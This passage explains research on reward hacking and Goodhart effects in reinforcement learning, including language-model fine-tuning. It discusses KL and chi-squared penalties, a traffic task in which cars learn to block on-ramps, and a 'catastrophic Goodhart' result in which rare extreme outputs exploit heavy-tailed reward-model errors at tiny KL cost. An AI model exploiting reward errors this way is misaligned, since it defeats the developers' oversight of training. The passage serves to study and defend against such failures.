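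They also prove that no penalty on action distributions can rule this out, whether it uses KL divergence or any of a large family of alternatives. Their example has four states. The recorded and true rewards agree in two of them. The other two are a good state, with a true reward of +1 and a recorded reward of −1, and a bad state where the signs are reversed. At $\gamma=0.99$, the reference policy leaves the good state for the bad one with probability 0.01 per step and can't return. The new policy leaves with probability 0.02.

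The policies differ in only one state, by 0.01, and if the two rewards have a correlation of 0.5, the average KL divergence is about 0.0003. But the new policy spends a third less time in the good state. On a scale from −100 to 100, its recorded value rises by 8.3 and its true value falls by the same amount. With a discount factor closer to 1, an even smaller change in actions produces almost the same shift.

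This example is consistent with the bound that holds for every reward, which allows a change of 200. One of the bound's two factors of the effective horizon accounts for how small differences in actions can build up into large differences in visited states. The objection applies to a penalty that ignores this factor and treats closeness in actions as closeness in outcomes.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose to limit the difference in visits directly. They assume that the recorded reward has a correlation $r>0$ with the true one over the states and actions the reference visits. Let $g$ be the rise in the average recorded reward per step and $h$ the rise in the average true reward, each in units of its standard deviation under the reference. Then

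$$h\ \ge\ \frac1r\Big(g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),\qquad \chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(d^{\text{new}}(s,a)-d^{\text{old}}(s,a)\big)^2}{d^{\text{old}}(s,a)},$$

where $d(s,a)$ is the share of discounted time a policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the part of the recorded reward that the true reward doesn't explain. In the four-state example, $g$ is 0.083 and the square root is 0.145, so the bound warns that the true reward may have fallen.

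Certifying an improvement is harder. By the same inequality, $g$ can't exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so to certify an improvement, the policy has to achieve at least a fraction $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of the largest possible gain for its $\chi^2$ divergence. That fraction is 87% for a correlation of 0.5, 44% for 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct environments where the true reward could improve but the bound is never positive.

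They compared the penalties in four simulated tasks. In the traffic task, for example, self-driving cars that maximised average speed learned to block the on-ramps so that traffic already on the motorway could flow freely. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the traffic and glucose figures in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
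| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Recorded reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| $\chi^2$ penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, training did far worse than the reference in every task. The penalty on actions prevented this but gave essentially no improvement in the pandemic and glucose tasks, whereas the penalty on visits helped in all four. These results use the best penalty strength, which the researchers chose using the true reward. A designer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't do that, although the penalties on visits also worked over a wider range of strengths.

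The objection mostly does not apply to a language model that writes a single reply. Each unfinished text can be reached in only one way, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the total KL divergence over actions then equals the KL divergence over visits. They expect the two to differ when models use tools or hold long conversations, because the same situation can arise in many ways and the outside world responds.

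*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a post about a paper of the same name, suggests stopping training early instead of adding a penalty. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. The post treats each reward as a direction in the space of possible visitation distributions. If the angle between the recorded reward and the true reward is below 90 degrees, moving in the recorded reward's direction also raises the true reward, until training reaches the edge of the space and has to change direction. Given an upper limit on the angle, the proposed algorithm stops before any change of direction that could lower the true reward.

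A reader objected that this assumes too much agreement. If a recorded reward is within a small error of the true one *everywhere*, optimising it does little harm, but in well-known failures the agreement breaks down completely outside ordinary conditions. For example, when the British offered money for dead snakes, people started breeding them. One of the researchers agreed that two rewards often look close only on behaviour people have already seen, while the angle the researchers use to compare rewards gives equal weight to all states and actions. The correlation in the $\chi^2$ bound requires agreement only on familiar behaviour, so the bound has to penalise leaving familiar states.

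### Rewards with heavy tails

All these limits on the change in value assume bounded rewards. Kwa and colleagues show that a KL limit can fail badly without that assumption. Suppose the error in the learned reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$. Then for any target for the learned reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

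The policy behaves like the reference nearly all the time and very rarely produces an output with an enormous error. To raise the average reward by 10, it can produce outputs with a reward above $t$ with probability $10/t$. The table shows how far this moves the policy from the reference if such outputs have probability $e^{-t}$ (a light tail) or $e^{-\sqrt t}$ (a heavy tail) under the reference.

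| Reward threshold $t$ | How often | KL, light tail | KL, heavy tail | Rényi divergence, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.092 | 86 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.0099 | 977 |
| 100,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 10 | 0.0010 | 9,968 |

When the reward has a light tail, raising it by 10 always requires a divergence of about 10 from the trusted policy, but with a heavy tail the required divergence goes to zero as the outputs become more extreme.

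Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, because the learned reward can grow without limit while true performance is no better than the reference's. If the true reward is bounded, the training is useless but not catastrophic, because a policy that differs from the reference on one output in ten million can't do much harm. The bound for every reward still holds in that case. But if the harm from a single output can have a heavy tail, the same theorem applies to harm, and a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the reference can have an arbitrarily bad expected outcome.

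Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. They think it more likely that the reward and the divergence both keep growing. They expect that if developers cap the divergence, the policy will lose ordinary quality before it loses its exploits, because making an exploit more extreme adds so little divergence. They also prove that weakening the penalty makes true performance grow without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice.

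To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The rewards for 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. They also searched directly for token sequences with very high rewards. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, despite a KL divergence of 13.35. The findings are reassuring for these models, but they concern the rewards rather than the errors, and later reward models may behave differently.

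Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalise large probability ratios more heavily. The table uses the version of order 2, which equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$. For the heavy tail in the table, this divergence rises as exploits become more extreme, whereas KL divergence falls. The researchers prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence limits the reward gain for a class of such tails. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model's token inputs, higher-order Rényi penalties reduced extreme rewards and kept the learned reward closer to a more reliable one than KL penalties did.

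A simpler remedy, which Kwa and colleagues also mention, is to cap the reward. Suppose the cap is 1, ordinary outputs earn 0, and the reference policy produces an exploit once in a million outputs. To raise its average reward by 0.5, the new policy has to use the exploit half the time, which requires a KL divergence of 6.2 from the reference. The cap forces the policy to exploit an error often, which makes the exploit much easier for people to notice, although the reward model itself remains uncorrected.
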